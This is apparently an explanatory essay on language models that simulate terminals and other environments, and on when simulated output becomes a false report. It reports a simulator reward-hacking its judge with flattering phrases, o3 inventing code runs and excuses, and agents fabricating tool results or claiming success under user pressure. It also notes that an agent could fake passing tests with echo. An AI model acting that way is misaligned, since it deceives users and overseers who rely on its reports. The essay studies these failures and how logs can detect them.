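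The Qwen Team trained its simulators in three stages, using more than ten million recorded sessions. The first stage used ordinary next-token training to teach the model to predict what an environment returns. The team added texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, takes some medical knowledge. Some tools mostly repeat their input, so the team excluded about 95% of the tokens in their replies from the training loss, since the model learns little from predicting them.

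In the second stage, the model learned to write out its reasoning before each prediction. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of about 10,000 examples, and a judge picked the best attempt or discarded the example if none was good enough. This left 7,094 training examples.

The third stage was reinforcement learning. A judge graded each prediction on the same five dimensions as the benchmark, and for some examples a program also checked whether the answer was right. The judge's grade had nine times the weight of the program's check.

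A judge's grade is only a substitute for fidelity, and the model learned to raise its grade without bringing the simulation closer to the real system. It added remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and key terms from the judge's instructions to the simulated output, and the judge graded these replies higher. The team reduced the problem by relying partly on the program's checks, requiring an exact match wherever the output was deterministic, and showing the judge only the predicted observation, not the model's reasoning.

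The team also tried a reward in which a judge decided whether an output could have come from a real environment. Training with this reward hardly made progress. When a prediction is nearly identical to the real output, a judge can't tell them apart, so its verdict is close to random. This test is therefore useful for poor simulators but becomes uninformative as they improve.

In another experiment, the team applied only the reinforcement learning stage to a 35-billion-parameter model, using only terminal sessions. The model's terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three domains this training didn't cover: from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in search and from 53.5 to 58.5 with software tools.

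The team concludes that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. That is plausible for software engineering, which also involves files and commands, but less convincing for search, because a model doesn't learn facts such as who directed a film from terminal sessions. The improvements in the other domains also appeared within the first ten training steps. Some of what the model learned may therefore have been how to apply knowledge it already had, or what kind of reply the judge scores highly, since the same five dimensions determined both the reward and the test scores.

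Some evidence suggests that simulators with better scores are more useful. The team trained an agent in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, a platform for everyday computer tasks that the simulator had not trained on. With Qwen-AgentWorld-397B as the simulator, the agent's score on one benchmark of such tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, which had scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, the agent didn't improve on the everyday-task benchmark and improved by only 1.3 points on another benchmark.

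### A stricter test of the state

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is a much stricter test. Each of its 1,632 items tests one behaviour of an environment, such as whether a value written many turns earlier is still there, and a single wrong value fails the item. The researchers obtained the correct responses by running the actions. A program marks predictions right or wrong where it can, and a language model judges the rest.

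GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the items, Grok 4.6 passed 28.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.0%, and the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.5%. The last two had been almost level on AgentWorldBench. Qwen-AgentWorld had trained on the same five dimensions that AgentWorldBench uses, which may have helped it more on that benchmark than with getting individual values right.

Four newer Claude models are hard to rank, because they refused many items and the researchers counted refusals as failures. Safeguards against cyberattacks caused nearly all the refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 26.4% of all items, but about 45% of those it answered.

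Averaged over all 20 models, the pass rate was 43% when the action changed nothing and 5% when it changed something not named in the action, such as a customer's orders, which disappear when an agent deletes the account. EnvSimBench had found similar omissions in older models. Almost all of the items with unnamed changes also come from long artificial sessions in which the relevant event often lies more than 40 turns back, so the result doesn't show whether the distance or the indirect change causes more of the failures. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 33.5% of the items with both, while the median for the other models was 2.2%. The newest models can evidently track such changes much better than their predecessors.

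### Decoy computers

Some simulated terminals serve as honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do and keep them away from real machines. These terminals have to convince intruders, who have good reason to be suspicious. A complete working computer makes a convincing decoy, but an intruder may use it to attack others. Many defenders therefore use programs such as Cowrie, which imitates a Linux shell with prewritten replies and a fake file system. Cowrie is safe, but it often fails when an intruder types something its developers didn't anticipate.

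A language model can attempt a reply to any command. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots (decoy computer systems) by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), traces the idea of using language models for them to McKee and Noever, who had ChatGPT imitate various systems in December 2022 and published the results in 2023. Other researchers have since built complete honeypots around language models and connected some of them to the internet.

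A natural test of a decoy is whether people can tell it from a real system, and early results disagree. In a study by Weber and colleagues, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found 52% of them convincing. The model had the most difficulty with long commands and those that combined several steps. Sladić and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, but found that security experts often couldn't identify the simulated replies. The results evidently depend on the choice of commands and the instructions to the judges, as well as on the model.

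Such a test can't detect plausible inventions. That hardly matters for a honeypot, but a developer who needs the simulated machine to behave like a particular real one learns little from the test.

An intruder might also tell the machine to download a file from a server the intruder controls. A language model can print a perfect progress bar, but no request will reach the server, which gives the decoy away. Timing is another clue, since a real machine answers `pwd` almost instantly. Bridges and colleagues also mention programs that a plain-text reply can't reproduce, such as `top`, which continuously updates a table of running processes, and the text editor `vim`.

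Researchers also measure how long intruders stay. In a three-week internet test by Guan and colleagues, attack sessions averaged 5.8 commands with the best language model and 3.0 with Cowrie. Most attacks on such machines come from automated scripts, which often stop when a command fails. Longer sessions therefore show that the model kept returning usable output, though not necessarily the output a real machine would have returned.

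### Three commands in a row

A simulated terminal's replies must be consistent with one another to be convincing. The benchmark *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested honeypots on 1,032 sessions, each with three commands typical of an intruder exploring a machine. The first command concerns the network, the second the software and the third the hardware. In one session, the commands look up the addresses of the wireless interface `wlan0`, then its settings, then its driver.

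The researchers ran every command on a real Linux computer. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each simulated reply agreed with the real one in meaning, type of information and form, without requiring the same details. It also judged whether each whole session was free of contradictions, and graded the session's usefulness to an intruder from 0 to 5. The table shows some of the 24 systems.

| System | Replies that agree with the real machine | Sessions without contradictions | Usefulness (0–5) |
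|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.56 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without reasoning | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The language models scored between 0.07 and 0.21 for consistency, compared with 0.45 for Cowrie. Cowrie supports few commands and produces little output, which leaves few opportunities for contradictions, so its higher score doesn't make it a better imitation of a Linux machine. The results for the two most consistent language models support this explanation, because both models are tiny and their replies were among the least realistic and least useful.

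The test's design also makes consistency harder. Wang and colleagues wrote the first command of each session by hand, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other two in advance, so every system received the same commands regardless of its replies. Suppose the first command lists all network interfaces, and the model invents a list containing only `eth0`. If the second command asks for the settings of `wlan0`, a model that prints them contradicts its own list. An error message would fit the list but differ from the real machine's output. A human intruder who had seen only `eth0` would have asked about that instead.

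The researchers acknowledge that later commands may name things chosen while they were building the dataset. They told GPT-5.4 to keep its commands general when the first one named nothing specific, which should have limited the problem, but they don't report how many sessions it affects. They could check by having the judge score the real computer's own replies. If it found contradictions in many of those sessions too, the low scores would reflect problems with the test more than the models' ability.

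The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 416 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sessions, and the two agreed about consistency in 97% of cases. But the judge found contradictions in 89% of that model's scored sessions, so calling every session inconsistent would have produced nearly as much agreement.

The most important limitation is that every language model had only the transcript to work from. The prompt included an instruction to keep details such as addresses and running services the same throughout, but no program stored those details. Malhotra had already added a stored file system to a honeypot in 2025, so that files created by an intruder would persist. But the test consisted of separate commands, so it couldn't show whether this helped.

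### Keeping the state outside the model

Trace2Env, which Long and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does store the state. It is meant for developers who have recordings of a system but no access to the system itself. Before any simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the recordings and compiles a "worldbook". The worldbook lists the actions the environment accepts, the kinds of facts worth tracking, recorded examples, and rules inferred from those examples.

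During a simulation, the worldbook stays the same, while a separate record holds the current state of the session. Suppose the user types `rm report.txt`. The simulating model looks up how the command behaves, then proposes an empty output and a change to the state that removes the file. A program applies the change to a copy of the record and checks it against the worldbook. The program updates the real record only if the change passes. When the user later types `cat report.txt`, the model can look up whether the file exists instead of relying on noticing a silent deletion far back in the transcript.

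A file that isn't in the record counts as unknown, not as missing, because a real machine would have contained other files before the session began. The check doesn't catch a proposed change that is wrong but breaks no rule in the worldbook, so that change enters the record.

The researchers tested the system by replay on 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory. The table compares the system with a simulator that has only a prompt and the transcript.

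| Game and simulator | Success in the real game (%) | Success in the simulation (%) | Success when replayed in the real game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

Agents did better in the prompted simulations than in the real games, but in ALFWorld almost none of that success was real. The unsupported `put` command described in the first section probably explains much of this, because ALFWorld tasks usually end with putting an object somewhere. In SciWorld, the improvement from 45% to 60% amounts to six tasks, so it is much less certain.

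These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from storing the state, because the worldbook also gave Trace2Env the game's actual commands, taken from 40 recorded games, which the prompted simulator didn't have. The simulators that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had no stored state, yet they achieved a consistency ratio of 0.96 in ALFWorld, compared with 0.91 for Trace2Env. But they had been trained on 40,000 recorded games and began each game with a full description of the starting state. In a game this small, a simulator that knows the rules may be able to stay consistent without storing the state.

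Long and colleagues separated the effects of the system's parts on the terminal samples from AgentWorldBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulating model. The full system scored 64.9, against 55.8 for the prompt alone. Removing the stored state lowered the score by about one point, hardly more than the measurement uncertainty. But each sample begins with a correct history from a real terminal and requires only one prediction, so the simulator's mistakes never build up. Storing the state should matter most in long simulated sessions, and a replay test with and without it would measure how much it helps.

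The full system is also slower and more expensive, averaging five model calls, 38 seconds and about 19 cents per prediction, compared with one call, 26 seconds and 4 cents for the prompt alone. A simpler version, which looks things up in a fixed way and then predicts in a single call, scored 63.1, took 20 seconds and cost about 5 cents. That may be fast enough for training an agent, but in a decoy system, a 20-second wait for the output of `pwd` could make an intruder suspicious.

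## When invented output is reported as real

A user who asks a chatbot to play a Linux terminal wants invented output. If the same user asks an assistant that cannot run code to test a piece of software, the assistant can still reply "48 passed in 3.21s", because the network predicts that line the same way it predicts a directory listing. In this case the line is a false report, and somebody may release faulty software because of it.

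### Where the model has to stop

An assistant that can actually run tests consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program begins the transcript with a list of tools. To use one, the model writes a call (structured text with the tool's name and arguments) and then a special token that ends its turn. The program stops sampling, runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and resumes sampling. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) write the running of the tool as z = τ(c), where τ is the tool, c the call and z the result. The model writes c before the tool runs and the answer afterwards, but z should come only from the tool.

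If the loop doesn't stop, the model will probably write z too, because a result usually follows a call in text where people or programs use tools. This was easy to see in early agents that worked in plain text. The tool's output belonged after the label `Observation:`, and the program had to stop the model when it wrote that label. If a developer left out this step, the agent would write its own observation, reason from it and answer the user without running any tool.

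Special tokens make the stop more reliable, but they only help if the model uses them. A model with no tools connected can write what looks like a tool call as ordinary text, so the program doesn't interrupt it. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, earlier Claude models frequently wrote both the call and the result, as if a shell or database had run.

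Errors can also occur when a model runs several tools at once. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports about Anthropic's coding agent. In one report, some calls in a batch were cancelled or seemed to return nothing, and the model made up tool output and an instruction from the user. This is what one would expect from a model that continues the transcript past the end of its own turn, but a bug report can't establish that this was the cause or how often it happens.

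The model can also skip the tool call. In an example from *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, a user asked Qwen3 for Apple's share price without giving it any tools. Qwen3 wrote in its reasoning that a tool called `get_stock_price` was available, then answered $193.67 without calling it. Llama 4, given the same question, replied that it couldn't access current prices. A better stop condition would not have prevented Qwen3's error, because it never wrote a call at which generation could stop.

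### The laptop o3 did not have

The best-known cases come from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory that tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They had not given o3 a tool for running code.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random 512-bit prime number. o3 gave a number and described the program and tests it said it had used to find it. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the number from its terminal. When asked for the real prime, it said that number was lost. In another conversation, o3 said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the result into its answer.

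The researchers first noticed this behaviour in their own conversations with o3. To find more examples, they had another language model talk to o3 and try to draw out false claims about running code, then sorted the transcripts with Docent, their own analysis tool. Earlier OpenAI reasoning models also made such claims, and the reasoning models made them more often than the company's GPT models. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

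Transluce suggested several causes. Some, such as the tendency to make up facts and training that rewards agreement with the user, apply to any chat model. Two others apply mainly to reasoning models. The first is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which also rewards lucky guesses. Imagining a code tool may also help a model solve some training problems. The second is that the software discards a reasoning model's working after each turn. If a user then asks how it got an answer, the model can no longer see what it did, so it has to admit this or make up a plausible method.

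### How often it happens

Studies from 2026 measure related failures under controlled conditions. Sethi and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool, such as one that looks up a bank balance, and made sure that the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined to give one for a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. With a typical instruction to base its answer on the tool's result, the model gave dishonest responses in 14.1% of 688 trials. The rate depended mostly on what the tool returned:

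| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout, marked as an error | 0.0 |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| A reply without the field needed | 14.0 |
| An outdated or expired value | 18.6 |
| A corrupted value, such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3 |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3 |

Every row except the first had the status "ok". The model reported the failure when the transcript marked the call as failed, but often didn't when it had to detect the failure itself.

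The figures overstate how often the model made up a value, though, because the researchers also counted a response as fabricated if it repeated an unusable value that the tool had returned, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!." That is a poor answer, but a customer would see at once that something had gone wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much more dangerous. The study doesn't give separate rates for copied and invented values, and the highest reported fabrication rates are for the two kinds of tool result that are easiest to copy.

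Models don't always report a failure, even when it is visible in their input. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed that the action or task had succeeded. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 6.0% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

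Most of these failures occurred when the user applied certain kinds of pressure. In the first three models tested, which included Claude and GPT, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. The rate must have been roughly 50% for the fifth kind of prompt, which asked the model to conceal the failure, since each kind made up a fifth of the tasks and the average was 28.5%. The near-zero rate for neutral requests is consistent with the result for marked errors in the table. But each kind of prompt came with different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The study also doesn't report whether a second person would have judged the responses the same way.

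In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced faults into 2,100 runs and compared each final answer with the correct one. The agent gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was highest, at 38.3% across all four models, when a result was missing part of its data. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It made this serious mistake by adding up real numbers without noticing that others were missing, not by inventing a tool result.

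Developers' own tests suggest that newer models do this less. Anthropic tests its models with prompts that ask for a tool the models don't have. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8%, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives a score of 89.5% for Opus 4.7, so both newer models still failed on more than a tenth of the prompts.

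Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives a much lower rate for a different test. An automatic classifier searched reinforcement learning sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of the new model's sessions, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same training environments. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. These sessions also include tasks where everything worked, whereas the other tests include only failures. The same document reports that the new model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state falsehoods it judges mostly harmless.

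### What the explanations predict

These false reports resemble transcripts in which tools were used, as we would expect if models produce them by imitating such transcripts. Older Claude models wrote invented results in the format of real ones. o3's excuses about a laptop and copying mistakes resemble what programmers write about their work, since people do have laptops and make such mistakes. Imitation would also explain false claims that bring the model no benefit. For example, an assistant doesn't look more competent by saying it spent an afternoon on a job it finished in under a minute, but a person given the same job might truthfully say so.

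Imitation alone doesn't explain why reasoning models made more of these claims than GPT models in Transluce's tests, but rewards during training might. *The Reasoning Trap*, a conference paper summarised by Claw Times, found that reinforcement learning to improve reasoning made models invent tools more often, even when they trained on mathematics problems that involved no tools. But it also found an increase when models reasoned step by step instead of answering directly, so rewards can't be the whole cause.

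A model's written reasoning can help distinguish a mistaken continuation from deliberate pretence. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the output of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when such requests are difficult, the model's reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception. They suspect that a training method in which OpenAI has models reason about its written policies is the cause, though they also offer other hypotheses. In contrast, Qwen3's reasoning about the share price included the claim that the tool existed, so its false answer agreed with its reasoning. Transluce couldn't make this comparison for o3 because OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning.

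Reasoning sometimes reduces fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct ones barely changed. Reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. But the models in *The Reasoning Trap* had no suitable tool, so reasoning about which tool to use could lead them to choose one that didn't exist.

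Lost reasoning can explain only some of o3's false claims. It fits the story of the lost prime, which o3 produced when the user asked about an earlier answer. It can't explain false claims made in the same reply as the answer, because the reasoning is still in the transcript at that point. It also can't explain the results of Sethi and colleagues, whose model had the tool's reply in its context. To measure the effect of losing the reasoning, researchers could ask the same follow-up question with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed, as Baldelli and colleagues did for hangman.

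None of this explains the 85% rate under forced choice. The models could see the failed call, and they reported similar failures correctly when nobody pushed them for an answer, so they were evidently complying with the user. Rewards for pleasing answers or ordinary training to follow instructions could produce this behavior. Naboulsi found the same ambiguity with invented citations.

The most plausible account combines these causes. The model produces convincing output by imitation, and its training and the user's demands affect how often it presents that output as real. This would explain why small changes to the instructions help so much. Sethi and colleagues required each answer to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action,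 and false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. Every tool call in both studies had failed, so neither shows how often a model with these instructions would wrongly report failure after a successful call.

### When a simulation becomes a false report

As with the invented contents of `notes.txt`, a reader can't tell from the output alone whether it is a requested simulation or an error. It becomes a false report when the assistant presents it as the result of an action that never happened or that returned something else.

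A claim to have run a program is false if the model only predicted the output, even if the prediction is correct. If a model correctly predicts that a program prints 33 without running it, "It should print 33" is accurate, but "I ran it and it printed 33" is false and gives the user false evidence that the answer is right.

An agent can also report invented output honestly. In a safety test such as ToolEmu, a second model invents the output of the agent's tools, such as a bank balance. An agent that passes on that balance has reported faithfully what its tool returned, even though there is no bank. An honest report therefore has to match the tool's output, whether or not that output was true.

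### Checking the record

Asking the model whether it ran the code is a poor check, since o3 answered such questions by making up more. The program that runs the model's tools can provide better evidence by recording every call, its arguments and the raw result, along with an identifier that links the call to its result. The developers' page *agent confabulates tool return values* gives code that keeps these raw results and compares the final answer with them.

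Such a log can distinguish failures that look the same to the user. Soni's *ToolFailBench* separates agents that skip a needed tool, agents that call it but ignore the result, and agents that add unsupported information afterwards. The log contains no call in the first case, while in the others it contains a call whose result contradicts the answer or doesn't support all of it.

Kaynar and colleagues automated part of this comparison. They first asked a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, but of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. In the later version, code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model still looks for problems while the agent works and checks whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent can revise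 its answer once. The later version reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

The system helped least when data was missing, reducing the rate of wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half a table matches a log that contains the same half, so a program could catch the error only by comparing the result with something else, such as the number of rows in the original table.

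The agent must also be unable to edit the log. An agent with terminal access can write "48 passed" to a file called `results.txt` without running any tests, and anyone who opens the file will see the result the agent reported. Only a record of the commands would show that the line came from `echo` and not from the test program.

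## What these cases show about what a language model simulates

The line "48 passed in 3.21s" can come from a test program, from an `echo` command or from a model that ran nothing. Training gives a model only the line, so the model may learn how test programs behave or merely what they print.

In 2022 janus argued that a good enough predictor learns about the processes themselves, and that people are only part of what it can simulate. The argument has three steps:

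1. The training text records many processes besides people choosing what to write.
2. Predicting this text well rewards a model for learning how those processes work.
3. A trained model can therefore run them, including in combinations that no training document contains.

The steps get harder to defend as they go on.

### What the text records

For the first step, janus pointed to the year in a timestamp, which depends on a clock and not on anyone's goals. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) adds cases where a person wrote the text but something else determined part of its content. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. Knowing the writers' habits perfectly would help a model predict the phrasing but not the numbers.

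This step is hardly in dispute. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains prediction as modelling the people who wrote a text, but acknowledges in a footnote that automated processes without intentions produced some text.

People often choose which machine output reaches the web. A programmer who asks for help on a forum may post the error and leave out the commands that worked. A perfect predictor of posted sessions would then predict more errors than a real machine produces, because it would have learned both how the machine behaves and what programmers choose to post.

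### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky's essay supports the second step by distinguishing prediction from imitation. A hash function turns any text into a string of apparently random characters. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. An imitator can easily write a convincing page by making up texts, computing their hashes and putting each hash before its text. But to predict a real page, a model has to give each text a high probability after reading only its hash, which requires reversing the hash function.

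Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage anything like this. He means the example to show that training keeps rewarding improvement well beyond the abilities of whoever wrote the text.

A model that simulates a terminal faces the predictor's problem even though it only has to imitate. Suppose a user runs `sha256sum notes.txt`, which prints the hash of a file, before anyone has opened the file. The model prints 64 plausible characters. When the user opens the file, the model has to write contents with exactly that hash, and no known method can find them. If the model had printed a word count of 37 instead, a careful model could write 37 words. To get the hash right, the model would have to write the contents in hidden reasoning before printing the hash, and compute the hash correctly from them. Otherwise the user can hash the contents on a real computer and find that the hashes don't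 match.

Predicting a process can take more states than generating it, even when the process is very simple. The sequence from the first section, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip, needs only three states to generate. An observer who knows the rule but arrives in the middle needs seven belief states to predict it, three for being certain of the position and four for different kinds of uncertainty. The other three-state process that Shai and colleagues used, in which the beliefs form a fractal, has infinitely many belief states.

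The same sequence shows how much tracking a process can reduce the training penalty, measured here in bits by using base-2 logarithms. A network that used only the fact that 0 and 1 are equally common would have a penalty of one bit per symbol. A network that also tracked its place in the cycle would have no penalty on the fixed 0 and 1 and a penalty of one bit on the coin flip, for an average of a third of a bit per symbol.

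Yudkowsky also applies the distinction to mistakes. An actress playing an error-prone person must work out which errors that person would make, so portraying them accurately doesn't make her equally error-prone. Some 1994 Pentium processors had a flaw that made them give about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. Likewise, a model that prints the wrong value when simulating one of these processors may be better at division than the processor was.

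Yudkowsky's essay concludes that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. One reply objects that the argument is about the training task, while the conclusion is about the trained models. That objection seems right, and Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading in the comments, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

The second step needs only the narrower reading. "Predictor" and "simulator" can also both apply, since the network predicts and running it in a loop produces a simulation. According to the reply that raised the objection, by 2024 developers were also training models in many ways other than predicting human text, so an argument about that task alone covers base models better than chat models.

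### From reward to ability

Training may not teach a network a process even when learning it would greatly reduce the network's penalty for wrong predictions. Suppose a training document gives a text and then its hash, so that the network can predict the hash by running the algorithm forwards. Learning to do this would reduce the penalty on the hash from 256 bits, four for each of its 64 characters, to zero. But a network that gets most of the algorithm right still predicts the wrong characters, and its penalty is almost as high as if it had guessed. Training improves a network through small changes that each lower the penalty a little, and hardly any such changes exist here.

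Different rules can also produce the same text. For example, one rule for `cat report.txt` prints the file's current contents if the file still exists, while another repeats the contents that the transcript last showed. They give the same output unless somebody has changed or deleted the file since then. If few training documents show such a case, a network can predict the output in nearly all of them with the copying rule, and it would have learned how terminal sessions usually look without learning how a file system works.

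The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Othello-GPT built a usable representation of the board from lists of moves, but many models kept adding when a prompt had redefined `+` as subtraction. Training on terminal sessions improved the Qwen Team's simulator in other domains, though perhaps partly by teaching it what the judge scored highly. A cleaner test of the third step would use a process that is new to the model and that no person controls.

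### Forecasting numbers that nobody chose

In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 long series of numbers without instructions or further training. Some series came from random processes with four states, with a randomly generated table of transition probabilities for each process. The model's predictions approached the true probabilities as the series got longer. Since the tables were random, the model can't have memorized them.

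Another set came from the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour:

xₜ₊₁ = r · xₜ · (1 − xₜ)

The researchers set r to 3.9 and added a little noise to x before each step. They wrote each value as a few digits and read the model's probabilities for each digit of the next value. The first digit divides the possible values into ten ranges, the second divides each of those into ten, and so on, so the digit probabilities together give a full probability distribution over the next value.

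The correct distribution is wider for some values of x than for others. Noise hardly affects the next value near x = 0.5, where the curve is almost flat, but the same noise has a much larger effect near 0 or 1, where the curve is steep. The model's predictions reflected this difference in spread as well as the average next value.

However, a forecaster can do well on chaotic series without using the system's equations. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested a program that finds the earlier stretch most similar to the latest few points and copies what came after it. On 135 chaotic systems, the program beat six neural networks built for forecasting. Its error also fell as the series got longer, in the way Liu and colleagues had observed for LLaMA-2, because a longer series usually contains a closer match. Zhang and Gilpin compare this copying to induction heads.

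LLaMA-2 got the spread of possible next values right, which copying a single match can't explain because it gives only one value. Combining many similar moments from the record could explain it. For the four-state processes, it would be enough to count how often each state followed each other state, and LLaMA-2's accuracy improved much as the accuracy of such a count does. These experiments therefore show that a language model can estimate the behaviour of an unfamiliar process from a record of it, but not that it finds the underlying equation. Leaving a range of x out of the record would help to test whether it finds the equation or copies from the record, since the equation covers the missing range and copying doesn't.

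### Belief states in ordinary language models

Shai and colleagues trained their networks only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 40 hidden Markov models, which have a few hidden states and fixed probabilities for what each state emits and which state follows. They designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models' training text is unlikely to have contained them.

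Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", with no explanation. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear probe could recover the correct beliefs about the hidden state from the activations, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also held more information about the beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could provide.

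The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that encoded the belief at the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards what the inserted belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not move them towards that target. This is good evidence that the models use the encoded belief. It is less clear how much they use the information it carries beyond the next letter's probabilities, because changing the belief also changes those probabilities.

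Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They compared 12 language models with standard prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models. The language models came close to the best possible predictions as the sequences grew, but no single method matched their behaviour everywhere. In Qwen3-1.7B, they could read the correct belief from early layers where overwriting it had no effect on the output. They could also read it in OLMo-2-1B, but overwriting it failed at every layer that they tried.

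Of the methods Dai and colleagues compared, a weighted combination of the last four symbols had the internal values that steered Qwen's output best. They conclude that language models learn an approximation based on a short window of recent symbols, rather than carrying out optimal step-by-step inference.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Balcells and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as an ideal predictor that remembers the last three to five letters. In these processes, the last few letters contain most of the available information about the hidden state, so a summary of them looks much like a belief about that state.

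In a file system, a deleted file stays deleted no matter how many unrelated commands follow. By contrast, in one of the slower processes that Dai and colleagues studied, the influence of an earlier state shrinks by about a tenth with each step and falls to 1% after 44 steps. A model that relies on recent symbols can therefore do very well on a hidden Markov model and still print the contents of a deleted file.

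Strings of letters are also very unlike ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a process inside English text. While a small Google model wrote 400,000 short passages, a program nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The program kept the same direction 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new network on the passages alone.

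A probe on the new network identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. A network trained on passages where the direction could jump anywhere scored 52% on the same test, so most of the tracking came from recognizing each direction in the wording. The remaining advantage came from knowing the order of the ring. It disappeared before the first switch in each passage, where the order can't help.

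In these studies, the researchers knew the hidden process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar structures in a language model reading ordinary text, where the hidden process is unknown. Only one candidate structure both predicted the model's next tokens and changed its output when researchers intervened on it.

### The terminal as a role

Another reading is that a language model always simulates somebody. On this view, a model that seems to simulate a terminal is simulating an author or an assistant who writes what a terminal would print.

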